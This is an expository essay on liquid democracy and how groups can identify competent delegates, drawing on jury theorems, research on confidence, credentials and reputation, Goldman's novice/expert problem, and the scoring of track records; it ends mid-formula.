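# Identifying experts in a group that can delegate its votes

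## Voting, delegation and competence

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each member of a group can, for each question, either vote or delegate the vote to another member, who may delegate it again. Its supporters hope it will improve decisions, since members who know little about a question can delegate to someone who knows more. Whether it does depends on how well members can tell who knows more and how much the group loses when they guess wrong.

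Suppose a five-person housing cooperative must decide whether its building's wiring meets the fire code. The correct answer is yes or no, regardless of how the members vote. In direct voting, each member casts one vote and the majority decides. A member can instead delegate their vote to another member, the delegate, who casts it along with their own. A delegate's voting weight is the number of votes they cast, including their own, so someone who receives two votes and doesn't pass them on has a weight of three. A member who abstains neither votes nor delegates, which increases each voter's share of the total vote.

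Competence is the probability that a member, voting directly, picks the correct option on a given question. It belongs to a person and a question together: the member who once rewired a flat might have a competence of 0.8 on the wiring and 0.5, no better than a coin, on the terms of the lease. An expert, for this purpose, is a member whose competence on the question is higher than most others', whatever their title or fame. In the notation of *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), voter i has competence p_i, and V_i is 1 if the vote of voter i turns out correct and 0 if it does not. A group of n voters is right when

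weight_1 · V_1 + weight_2 · V_2 + … + weight_n · V_n > n/2.

Under direct voting every weight is 1. A member who delegates has weight 0.

Vote delegation is a much older idea than the software now used for it. In *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed letting parliamentary candidates transfer their votes to other candidates, so that votes beyond what a candidate needed would not be wasted. Behrens (2017) points out in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy* that ordinary voters could not transfer their votes under this scheme. James Miller (1969) proposed giving them that power in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*. He expected every home to have a computer console, on which citizens would vote on each issue themselves or name a proxy for as long as they liked, with the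 right to withdraw the proxy from one hour to the next. Behrens traces chains of delegation, in which a delegate passes votes on to another delegate, to the computer scientist Bryan Ford, around 2002.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now the standard argument for counting everyone's vote. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that every voter has the same competence p (the probability of choosing the correct option), that p is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) lists two further conditions: the voters have a common interest, and each votes sincerely.

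If five voters each have a competence of 0.6, the majority is right when at least three of them vote correctly. Exactly three are correct with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, since there are ten ways to choose the three. Exactly four are correct with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and all five with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. The sum is 0.683, so the group is right 68.3% of the time, although each member is right only 60% of the time. A majority of 25 such voters would be right 84.6% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Larger groups do better because, by the law of large numbers, their share of correct votes settles close to 0.6, which is more than half.

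By the same arithmetic, majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter's competence is below one half. The majority of five voters with a competence of 0.4 is right 31.7% of the time, and adding more such voters pushes the figure towards zero.

Independence is probably the hardest of the conditions to meet. A secret ballot keeps voters from copying one another, but voters who rely on the same witness, use the same method or sit in the same hot room still tend to go wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such common causes as the normal case. With common causes in the model, a growing group's accuracy approaches, roughly, the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, rather than certainty. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews a related 1989 result by Boland and colleagues, which shows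 that a single highly influential source can cap a group's accuracy however many voters join.

The theorem's assumption of equal competence is also unrealistic, but part of its conclusion holds without it. If errors are independent and average competence is above one half, a very large group is still almost certain to decide correctly. However, adding members no longer always improves accuracy. New members who are much less competent than the existing ones can make the group less accurate, because the drop in average competence can outweigh the benefit of having more votes. This is the argument for letting members delegate their votes to more competent ones.

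### What a group gains and loses when votes move

Suppose four members of the cooperative have a competence of 0.6 on the wiring, the fifth has 0.8, and their errors are independent. Direct voting gets the answer right 75.2% of the time. The expert alone would be right 80% of the time, so the group does best if the other four delegate their votes to the expert.

If the expert's competence drops to 0.7, direct voting is right 71.7% of the time. If the other four voters all delegate to the expert, the group is right only 70% of the time, even though each of them chose someone more competent than themselves.

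| Votes the expert casts | Average competence per vote (expert at 0.7) | Group is right (expert at 0.7) | Average competence per vote (expert at 0.8) | Group is right (expert at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct voting) | 0.62 | 71.7% | 0.64 | 75.2% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 72.0% | 0.68 | 79.2% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 70.0% | 0.72 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 70.0% | 0.80 | 80.0% |

When the expert's competence is 0.7, one delegation helps a little. The expert then has two of the five votes and is outvoted only if the other three voters all disagree. A second delegation gives the expert three votes, and from then on the others cannot correct the expert's mistakes, even though each delegation still raises the average competence behind the votes.

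Delegation raises the average competence of those who vote, but it lowers the number of independent judgments that go into the result. Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, point out that voters who delegate can no longer use their vote to express what they know, and even a poorly informed voter usually knows something. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) find a similar trade-off in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*. In their model, where everybody knows who the experts are, some amount of delegation can always beat universal direct voting, provided that voters delegate sparingly.

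The harm from relying on a few delegates grows with the size of the group, because a large group has more independent judgments to lose. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) describe a large group where each ordinary member is right 60% of the time and direct voting is almost certain to succeed. If everyone delegates to one member who is right 70% of the time on average, the group's success rate drops to 70%. Concentration occurs when a few delegates, or just one, hold so much voting weight that their errors decide the result. Delegation can do worse than direct voting even when every delegate is better informed than the voters who chose them. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) assumed that votes move only to better-informed voters, and still proved that no rule based on each voter's immediate contacts can beat direct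 voting on some networks without doing worse on others.

### What a delegator might need to know

A member of the cooperative who is considering delegating a vote to the neighbour who rewired a flat could ask four questions: whether the neighbour is a better judge of the issue than the member is, how much better, whether the neighbour is right more than half the time, and whether the neighbour's mistakes would coincide with those of the other people collecting votes.

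The question "who is the expert?" combines more than one question, and a method of finding experts can settle who is better while leaving the rest open. For example, if a test or gossip gave the members a perfectly accurate ranking of everyone's competence on wiring, each of them would know who is better, but the other questions would remain.

Members may know who is more competent without knowing by how much, and the table above gives an idea of how much this can hurt the group's decisions. Both versions of the cooperative have the same ranking, but everyone else should delegate if the top member's competence is 0.8, while only one member should if it is 0.7. When competences are known and errors are independent, the ideal weight for each vote is the log-odds of the voter's competence, which can't be calculated from a ranking alone.

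The members also don't know whether the best among them is any good in absolute terms. Suppose they are voting on whether a house has modern wiring, and a previous owner fitted new sockets to old cable, so that most people who look around wrongly conclude that it does. Four members might each have a 0.4 chance of being right, and the best member 0.45. Delegating to the best member improves on direct voting, but the group still does worse than a coin toss. The same members may be right on most other questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that competence depends on the class of questions: a person may be right on most questions about guilt or innocence but wrong on most of those where a lying witness seems honest. A good reputation earned on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of competence on misleading ones.

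Shared errors are the subtlest of the four, since a delegator can know each person's average competence exactly and still miss them. Gilbert and colleagues construct a case in which a public report, such as an audit, comes out after members delegate but before the vote. The report is as likely to mislead as to help. Half of the members ignore it and have a competence of 0.6 either way. The other half follow it and are always right when it helps but right only 30% of the time when it misleads, so their average competence is 0.65.

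Members who follow the report are right more than half the time and are better on average, by a known margin, than members who ignore it, so the averages favour delegating to them. But if each member who ignores the report delegates to a different follower, a large group succeeds only when the report helps, which is half the time, because the followers all fail together. Direct voting does no better, for the same reason. If each follower instead delegates to a different member who ignores the report, the group is almost certain to be right, even though every delegated vote goes to someone with lower average competence. The numbers are contrived because the example is only meant to prove that ordering people by average competence can mislead. The mechanism seems ordinary, though, since people who read the same newspaper or trained under the same teacher could easily behave like the followers.

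Misidentification means delegating votes to someone less competent than the delegator believed, even if that person is the most competent member of the group. A group that correctly identifies its expert but puts their competence at 0.8 when it is 0.7 will delegate too much.

Theorists have mostly assumed that voters can identify experts, without explaining how. In the model by Mooers and colleagues, the experts' identities are public knowledge. In the model by Gilbert and colleagues, each voter receives labels that mark which contacts are better, and under which kind of report. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a reputation or certification system might supply these labels, but leave learning reliable ones to future work.

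### Questions without an agreed correct answer

Everything so far assumes that one option is correct regardless of how the group decides. That is clearly true of the wiring. But suppose the wiring passes, and the cooperative must now choose between spending its savings on a lift and cutting everyone's rent. An engineer can estimate what the lift would cost, but can't tell the members how much a neighbour's trouble with the stairs should count against their own rent.

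Philosophers disagree about which questions have correct answers. Questions of taste may have none, and it is unsettled whether moral and political questions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that jury theorems don't require universal moral facts and can rely instead on a standard that the society settled on before the vote, if one exists. Often the problem is simply that voters are answering different questions. In a presidential election, some may be asking who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy what citizens want, and the right candidate by one measure can be the wrong one by the other.

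Research on liquid democracy has divided along this line. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, separate models in which voters delegate to find out a truth from models in which they delegate to get what they prefer. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy With Two Opposing Factions*, study a pure case of the second kind, in which each faction arranges its delegations to maximise its chance of winning. Competence as defined above has no meaning in this case because there is no correct answer.

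Most real decisions involve both facts and values, so a delegator has to consider both when choosing a proxy. James Green-Armytage, who worked out one of the early schemes for chains of delegation, described the ideal proxy in *Direct Democracy by Delegable Proxy* (2005) as someone who has had time to study the issue and who shares the voter's values and beliefs. Someone can easily have one without the other. The model by Dhillon and colleagues includes partisans, who back the same option whatever the facts are, and a voter who cannot see other people's motives may delegate to a partisan without knowing it. This could happen even with the wiring. The member who understands it best may be an electrician who would get the contract to replace it and who will vote that it fails the code in any case. Competence depends on how people vote, so the electrician's competence on this question is zero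 whenever the wiring is sound, regardless of what the electrician knows.

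## Choosing experts by self-declaration, credentials and reputation

A cooperative with no test and no records can still look for its expert with little effort by asking who knows about wiring, looking at people's certificates, or going by what members think of one another. A self-declaration expresses a person's belief about their own ability. A credential means that an examiner or employer once judged them competent, and a reputation is what the people around them think now. All three are opinions about competence, so they help only if they tend to be right.

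### Self-declared experts

People who put themselves forward as experts are claiming to be more accurate than others in the group, which is harder to know than their own accuracy. A member who has inspected a lot of wiring may know that she gets about seven cases in ten right. But whether the others should delegate to her depends on whether they would get six in ten or eight, and she can't learn that from her own record.

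People also seem to pick up overconfidence about their rank from one another. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues ran six studies on this and found that people who worked together in randomly assigned pairs moved towards similar levels of overconfidence about how well they ranked. In a controlled experiment, just watching overconfident peers made people more overconfident, and the effect carried over to other tasks and lasted for days. If a few members of a group overstate their ability, others may start doing the same without having learned anything.

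*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested self-declared experts on the 2018 US midterm elections. Five days before the vote, 309 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each predicted the winners of 25 races drawn at random from a list of 110. They also rated their own political knowledge and took a 14-question test of it. The 32 people (10.4% of the sample) who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" counted as self-assessed experts. The researchers had planned to compare them with the top fifth on the test, but 116 people got every question right, so all 116 counted as tested experts.

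| Who predicted | People | Average person was right | Majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 309 | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| Self-assessed experts | 32 | 68.2% | 77.3% |
| Experts chosen by the knowledge test | 116 | 67.0% | 79.6% |

Individually, the self-assessed experts were clearly better than average, and even slightly better than the people with perfect test scores. But their majority vote did worse than that of the whole sample, probably because there were so few of them. Each race had about 70 predictions from the whole sample, about 26 from the tested experts and only about seven from the self-assessed experts, whose errors therefore averaged out far less.

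If errors had been independent and all races equally hard, a majority vote of the whole sample of seventy people, each right 60.8% of the time, would have been correct in about 97% of races, and a majority vote of seven people at 68.2% would have been correct in about 85%. Both groups scored below 80%, presumably because some races misled most people.

The gap between 77.3% and 79.1% is only two races out of 110, far too few to prove that self-assessed experts make a worse electorate. But a group that gave them all its votes, in equal shares, would have gained no accuracy. The choice of experts mattered more under the surprisingly popular method, which picks whichever answer more people give than the group expected. This method got 91 races right with the tested experts and 79 with the self-assessed ones.

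People in these studies gained nothing by claiming to be experts, and few did. When Rutchick and colleagues asked 227 psychology students about American football, only six called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Among 130 people recruited mostly from online basketball and betting forums, 21 said the same about basketball. The forum sample did know more, averaging 12.6 out of 19 on a basketball quiz, compared with 3.4 for students. When people neither gain nor lose by claiming expertise, the claim seems to carry some information.

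The prospect of receiving votes changes who has a reason to claim expertise. Suppose that ten of a cooperative's 100 members are experts on wiring. If eight of them declare themselves experts, along with four of the other 90 members, then two thirds of the self-declared experts are real ones. If declaring also brings in votes, and 32 of the 90 declare because they want them, the same eight experts are among 40 claimants, and a member who picks one at random has a one in five chance of finding an expert. Some claimants will be sincerely overconfident, and others, like an electrician who hopes for the rewiring contract, will know the subject well but want a particular result. A careful expert may stay quiet, because a mistake is worse when it carries 30 votes instead of one.

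A sudden rise in the number of people claiming expertise, once such claims start to bring votes, would be a warning sign. But the group would need scored test questions to see how many of the new claims are false.

### Confidence during a discussion

Members can also declare their expertise on each question separately, by how confident they sound. An advantage over a general claim to be an expert is that someone who knows the fuse box but not the cabling can sound confident about one and hesitant about the other.

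Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied how pairs of people use each other's confidence. The partners saw two brief displays and had to say which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each answered alone. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer, and then they learned the correct one. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is how sharply the person's answers switch from one display to the other as the difference in contrast grows. They compared the pairs with a model in which partners share only their confidence and take each other's confidence at face value. In this model, the best sensitivity a pair can reach is

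s_pair = (s_1 + s_2) / √2.

Two equally sensitive partners are then 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. If the weaker partner is r times as sensitive as the stronger one, the pair does better than the stronger partner alone only when 1 + r exceeds √2, which means r must be above about 0.41. Below that, the stronger partner would do better to ignore the weaker one.

The pairs behaved much as the model predicted. In one experiment, 15 pairs of similarly able partners gave better joint answers than the better partner did alone. In another, the benefit disappeared on trials where the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, and most of the pairs whose ratio fell below 0.4 did worse than their better member. Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020) replicated the main pattern in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, finding that pairs beat their better member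 mainly when the two were about equally able.

A follow-up, *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, suggests why unequal pairs fail. The partners seem to pass on a single quantity, the strength of an impression divided by its unreliability, so the listener can't separate the two. A weak observer with a vivid impression therefore sounds much like a strong observer with good evidence.

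Bahrami and colleagues found that partners who could talk gained from working together even when nobody told them the correct answers. Partners who learned the correct answers but could share only their choices did no better than the more accurate partner alone. This is a problem for standing delegations, which are more like the second arrangement. The delegator judges in advance who is usually right and never hears how sure the delegate is about a particular question.

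Larger groups use confidence too, though less than they should. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, had seven groups of three students judge whether a coin was fair or biased, after each student had seen a different series of tosses. If one student is 76% sure and the other two are each 51% sure of the opposite, the ideal log-odds weights are 1.15 against 0.04 and 0.04, so the group should side with the confident student and be 75% sure. The real groups were about as accurate as a calculation using such weights, and more accurate than a simple majority, but they weighted their members more equally than the calculation did. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because the students had independent evidence by design and earlier work had shown that people's confidence in this task matches their accuracy well.

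Partners who differ in ability are more strongly inclined to give each other's opinions equal weight. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reported on experiments in which Mahmoodi and colleagues tested 98 men in pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. The partners weighted each other's opinions nearly equally, whatever the real difference between them. They still did this when they saw a running score of who was doing better, and when they were offered money for accurate joint decisions. The better partner gave the weaker one's opinions too much weight, and the weaker partner gave the better one's too little. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may treat each other equally because it avoids conflict and spreads the responsibility for a difficult decision.

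This equality bias does more harm when the expert is more competent. In the five-person cooperative described earlier, equal weights barely reduce the group's accuracy when the expert's competence is 0.7, but reduce it by almost five percentage points when the expert's competence is 0.8.

Confidence is a worse guide when it spreads between people or comes from the wrong source. Partners who work together for a while tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides the differences in ability a listener is looking for. In *Learning to Make Collective Decisions*, pairs who could both talk and see each other's ratings escalated their confidence more than pairs who only saw the ratings, but were no more accurate. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), groups of two to four people had to agree on one of four targets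 by sliding their fingers across a shared touchscreen, without speaking. Confident members were more likely to get their way even when they were wrong. The groups did better than their average member, but only 11 of the 44 did better than their best member. Unlike in the work with pairs, differences in ability within a group didn't predict which groups gained.

Confidence is most misleading on questions that fool most people. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, found that people's confidence in an answer depends on how many others give the same answer, not on whether it is correct. The more confident person is therefore usually right on questions that most people get right, but on questions that most people get wrong, those who give the wrong answer are more confident than those who give the right one. In the house with new sockets on old cable,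 the members who had looked at the sockets would be sure that the wiring was modern, and the group would do worse by following its most confident members than by picking members at random. Nothing in the discussion would reveal the mistake, because the confident members would agree with one another.

### Credentials and the esteem of colleagues

People who don't trust self-promotion may prefer to rely on a person's training and their colleagues' opinion of them. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well that works among professionals. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people who worked on animal, plant and human health, ranging from near-beginners to people with 50 years of experience. The participants introduced themselves briefly, and in some workshops most had never met. Each then privately rated everyone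 present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

Each participant then answered five to ten factual questions about quantities and probabilities that the organisers could check against unpublished results, regulatory databases and similar sources. They gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. After seeing and discussing one another's answers, they answered again in private.

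To score the best guesses, the researchers rescaled the group's guesses and the true value for each question so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The error is the absolute value of log₁₀((r + 1)/(x + 1)), where r is the rescaled guess and x is the rescaled true value, averaged over the questions. A perfect score is 0. The rescaling keeps one wild guess, or one question about very large numbers, from dominating the result.

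The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. In the last two columns a positive number means that people with higher status were more accurate. (The signs there are the reverse of the published ones, which relate status to error.)

| Workshop (people) | Status and years of experience | Status and self-rating | Status and accuracy, before discussion | Status and accuracy, after discussion |
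|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine (21) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity (24) | 0.49 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology (13) | 0.51 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health (25) | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis (20) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology (14) | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of one another correlated with years of experience in every workshop, and less consistently with degrees and publications. The ratings also matched participants' ratings of themselves, with a correlation of 0.85 across all workshops, even though some participants had only a one-minute introduction to go on. None of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status can't identify the most accurate people, and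 that testing is the only way to find them.

That claim is a little too strong. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected in each workshop. A weighted average of the six correlations is about 0.19 before the discussion and 0.18 after it, both just short of significance. A five-question test also measures ability only roughly, which pushes correlations towards zero. Reputation may therefore have carried some information about accuracy. But a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people, which is a weak basis for transferring votes.

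The participants were also all professionals chosen by the organisers for their relevant training, so a weak relationship among them doesn't mean that specialists are no better than the public. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. They add that experience improves judgment where feedback is quick, clear and personal, as it is for weather forecasters. A credential might therefore help a group choose an electrician over a bookkeeper to judge the wiring, but be no help in choosing between two electricians.

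The workshops raise another concern about delegation. If members of such a group could delegate, they would mostly choose the same few people, because they agree about who has high status. This would concentrate the votes but barely raise the average competence with which they were cast. Checking self-ratings against peer ratings wouldn't help a delegator much, because both apparently come from the same facts about a person's career and so provide little independent evidence.

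After the discussion, the average of the group's guesses was at least about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's guesses in every workshop except the one on risk analysis, where that person came second overall and slightly beat the average. The comparison somewhat favors the groups, because it uses their answers from after the discussion but the most highly regarded person's answers from before it.

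Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested personal attributes more directly in a later study of the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef or the number of days on which the water would be warmer than 28°C, and could later check 13 of them. They scored accuracy with the same formula, and calibration by how often a person's ranges contained the true value, after adjusting each range so that it should contain that value 80% of the time.

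Most of what participants might put on a CV made no clear difference to how well they did. Those with a doctorate or professorship did no better than those without, nor did having already given expert advice on the reef help. Age, nationality and type of employer didn't matter either. People with more years of experience rated themselves higher, but neither experience nor self-rating had any important correlation with accuracy on questions in a person's own area.

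Publication was a partial exception. The 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't, by 0.154, or two questions out of 13. The number of publications made no difference. Hemming and colleagues compared many attributes, so one or two differences of this size could turn up by chance. If the difference is real, having to defend a claim in print once may teach people to leave room for error. A well-calibrated delegate is more likely to know when to decline a vote, but may be no more likely to get a yes-or-no question right.

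The clearest difference was between men, whose ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, and women, whose ranges did so 81% of the time. This was partly because women gave somewhat wider ranges, but their best guesses were also slightly more accurate. Yet the people whom participants named as experts included 85 men and 37 women. The study has no figures on the balance of men and women in the field, so the nominations may simply reflect who works there. Still, a group that delegated according to these nominations would have favoured men, who were more overconfident. Only 13 of the nominated experts took part. Their scores overlapped heavily with those of six people whom colleagues had nominated as novices, and the most accurate participants had joined the study by other routes.

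### Goldman's novice and two experts

Suppose two electricians inspect the cooperative's wiring and disagree. The members can't settle the matter by inspecting the wiring themselves, because they don't know enough to judge it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this the standard form of the problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether someone who is still a novice can have good reasons to believe one supposed expert rather than another. John Hardwig had argued that such trust is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's.

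Goldman requires more of an expert than being better than most others in the group. An expert must also have many true beliefs about the subject and be able to apply them to new questions. The cooperative member who did best in the house with new sockets was right 45% of the time and wouldn't qualify. Goldman also distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one.

He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

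- the arguments that the rival experts give
- agreement from other supposed experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

Novices can seldom check the arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. But novices can watch how the argument goes. If one electrician answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is weaker evidence, since a practised debater can sound well informed without being so.

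Goldman treats credentials as a kind of recorded agreement, because an examiner certifies people who have mastered what the examiner considers basic. Credentials are therefore only as good as the examiners. He cites Robyn Dawes, who attacked the mental health profession after finding plenty of credentials but little proven expertise. The workshops raise a problem for appraisals in general, because the raters were professionals in the same field and their ratings were still a poor guide to accuracy.

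Evidence of an expert's interests is often the easiest kind for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. An interest shared by a whole profession is much harder to spot, because every expert consulted may have it.

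Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Anyone in Santa Fe in 2130 can check whether an eclipse occurs on the predicted day, even though only an astronomer could make that prediction today. Likewise, a novice can see that the lights work after an electrician's repair without knowing how the electrician fixed them. But such records are often unavailable when a decision is due, as Goldman admits is the case for jurors.

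*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices shouldn't try to settle a question that experts dispute, but argues that judging the experts' reliability won't reliably lead novices to a better justified belief either. If that is right, it may be sensible for someone who only wants to know the truth to suspend judgment. A voter doesn't quite have that option, because abstaining leaves more of the decision to other voters, including those who chose the wrong expert.

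In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve deference, arguing that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices and are subject to much the same biases. The objection is most convincing for forecasts and risk assessments, where experts get slow or ambiguous feedback, and much less so for a repair, where an electrician finds out the same afternoon whether it worked.

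### When novices copy one another

Members of a group that delegates can see, or hear about, whom others have chosen, and it is tempting to count those choices as evidence. Goldman shows when such counting goes wrong. Let H be the claim that the wiring is safe, and suppose that X and Y both say that it is. Their agreement should shift a listener's odds on H by

[P(X says H, if H is true) / P(X says H, if H is false)] × [P(Y says H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y says H, if X does and H is false)].

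If X is right 80% of the time either way, the first ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which takes a listener from even odds to 80%. If Y is just as good and reaches a view independently, the second ratio is also 4, and the two together take the listener to 94%. But if Y just repeats X, the second ratio is 1/1, and the listener should stay at 80%. The same is true if Y repeats X only half the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong. Adding more followers of this kind, even a thousand, should still leave the listener at 80%.

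Goldman's argument was about followers of a guru, but it applies equally to delegations. Suppose that a neighbour holds 40 votes on the wiring because one member once watched her rewire a flat and 39 others followed that member's lead. The total looks like 40 favourable judgments, but only one member based the decision on seeing her work. A newcomer who delegates to her because she has 40 votes raises the total to 41, which makes her look even more skilled to the next person.

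People can guard against this to some extent if they can see how the agreement came about. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* describes experiments in which people read about a five-person team whose members voted aloud, in turn, on two designs for a model aeroplane. Participants inferred from the order of speaking, and from whether the first speaker was popular, that later speakers might only be going along. A total of delegated votes shows neither the order in which people chose nor whether the first of them was popular.

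Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, agreement therefore loses the most value when members copy each other, as does any reputation that the novices themselves have created. A certificate keeps its value because the examiner issued it without regard to what the members now think. A fact about someone's interests also keeps its value. If one member discovers that the electrician would get the rewiring contract, the others can check this for themselves, and repeating it doesn't make it less true. Arguments remain useful if members listen to them separately, though members who are all impressed by the same fluent speaker will make the same mistake without copying anyone.

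A delegate who holds many votes can seem to have a good track record because those votes help decide the outcome. Someone who casts 40 of a cooperative's 100 votes will be on the winning side of most close decisions, whether or not the decisions are right. Members who mistake winning for being right will then delegate more votes to that person. A track record is evidence of competence only if it compares the delegate's own answers with how things turned out, rather than with what the group decided.

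## Choosing experts by their record on past questions

The most direct way to estimate a member's competence is to count how often they have been right. Few groups keep such counts, but many can produce them by testing members on questions with known answers.

The first step is to find test questions that resemble the real one. The housing cooperative could collect photographs of the wiring in 40 flats that an inspector has passed or failed, and ask each member to judge the wiring without seeing the inspector's verdicts. Some of these flats should have new sockets on old cable, because the test needs misleading cases to show which members can recognise them.

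The group then scores the answers. For yes-or-no answers, the score can simply be the share that are correct. Probabilities carry more information, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, score them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2 × (p − y)²,

where p is the probability the person gave to the event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

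If members answer different questions, those who happened to get easy ones will look better than they are. A common correction is to subtract the question's average score from each member's score, then divide by the standard deviation of the scores on that question. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of their peers on it. Avoiding hard questions therefore brought no advantage over a typical forecaster.

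After also correcting for luck, the group selects its experts and tests them again on questions it didn't use to select them. Without this check, any method looks better than it is. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by their past performance beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. The advantage was smaller on questions held back for testing.

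### How many questions a test needs

Suppose one member has a competence of 0.7 and another 0.6, and their errors are independent. On a 20-question test, the better member gets two more answers right on average. But the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is three answers, so the weaker member often scores higher by luck. The table uses a normal approximation.

| Test questions | Better member scores higher | Tie | Weaker member scores higher |
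|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| 50 | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| 100 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 200 | 98% | under 1% | 2% |

Halving the gap in competence between two members roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart with the same reliability.

Even when a test ranks people correctly, it exaggerates how good the top scorers are. People with very high scores tend to have been lucky as well as able, and since the luck doesn't carry over, their next scores are usually closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group can allow for it by shrinking each score towards the average:

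expected competence = m + r × (score − m), with r = s² / (s² + m(1 − m)/n).

Here m is the average competence in the group, s is the standard deviation of competence across members, and n is the number of questions. The factor r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in competence rather than luck.

Suppose competence in the cooperative averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one member scores 0.75 on 40 questions. Real differences contribute 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance of the scores, and luck contributes 0.6 × 0.4 / 40 = 0.006, so r, the share of the variance due to real differences, is about 0.29. The member's expected competence is 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.15, or about 0.64, so taking the 0.75 at face value would be misidentification. The same score on 200 questions would imply an expected competence of about 0.70.

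The group won't know s in advance but can estimate it from the test scores. If the scores vary no more than they would by luck alone, they provide no evidence that anyone is an expert, even if the top score is high.

This check matters most when there are many candidates. If 100 members all have a competence of 0.6 and each answers 20 questions, there is an 80% chance that at least one gets 17 or more right. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes an economist who forecast unusually well in the second half of 2005 but ranked 34th for accuracy on economic growth and 32nd on inflation in the following six months.

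### Cooke's seed questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of testing experts who estimate unknown quantities, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea level. The experts first answer seed questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that is as likely to be too high as too low, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

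These values mark out four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is well calibrated. The method measures how far the expert departs from this with

T = 2N × [s_1 ln(s_1/p_1) + … + s_4 ln(s_4/p_4)],

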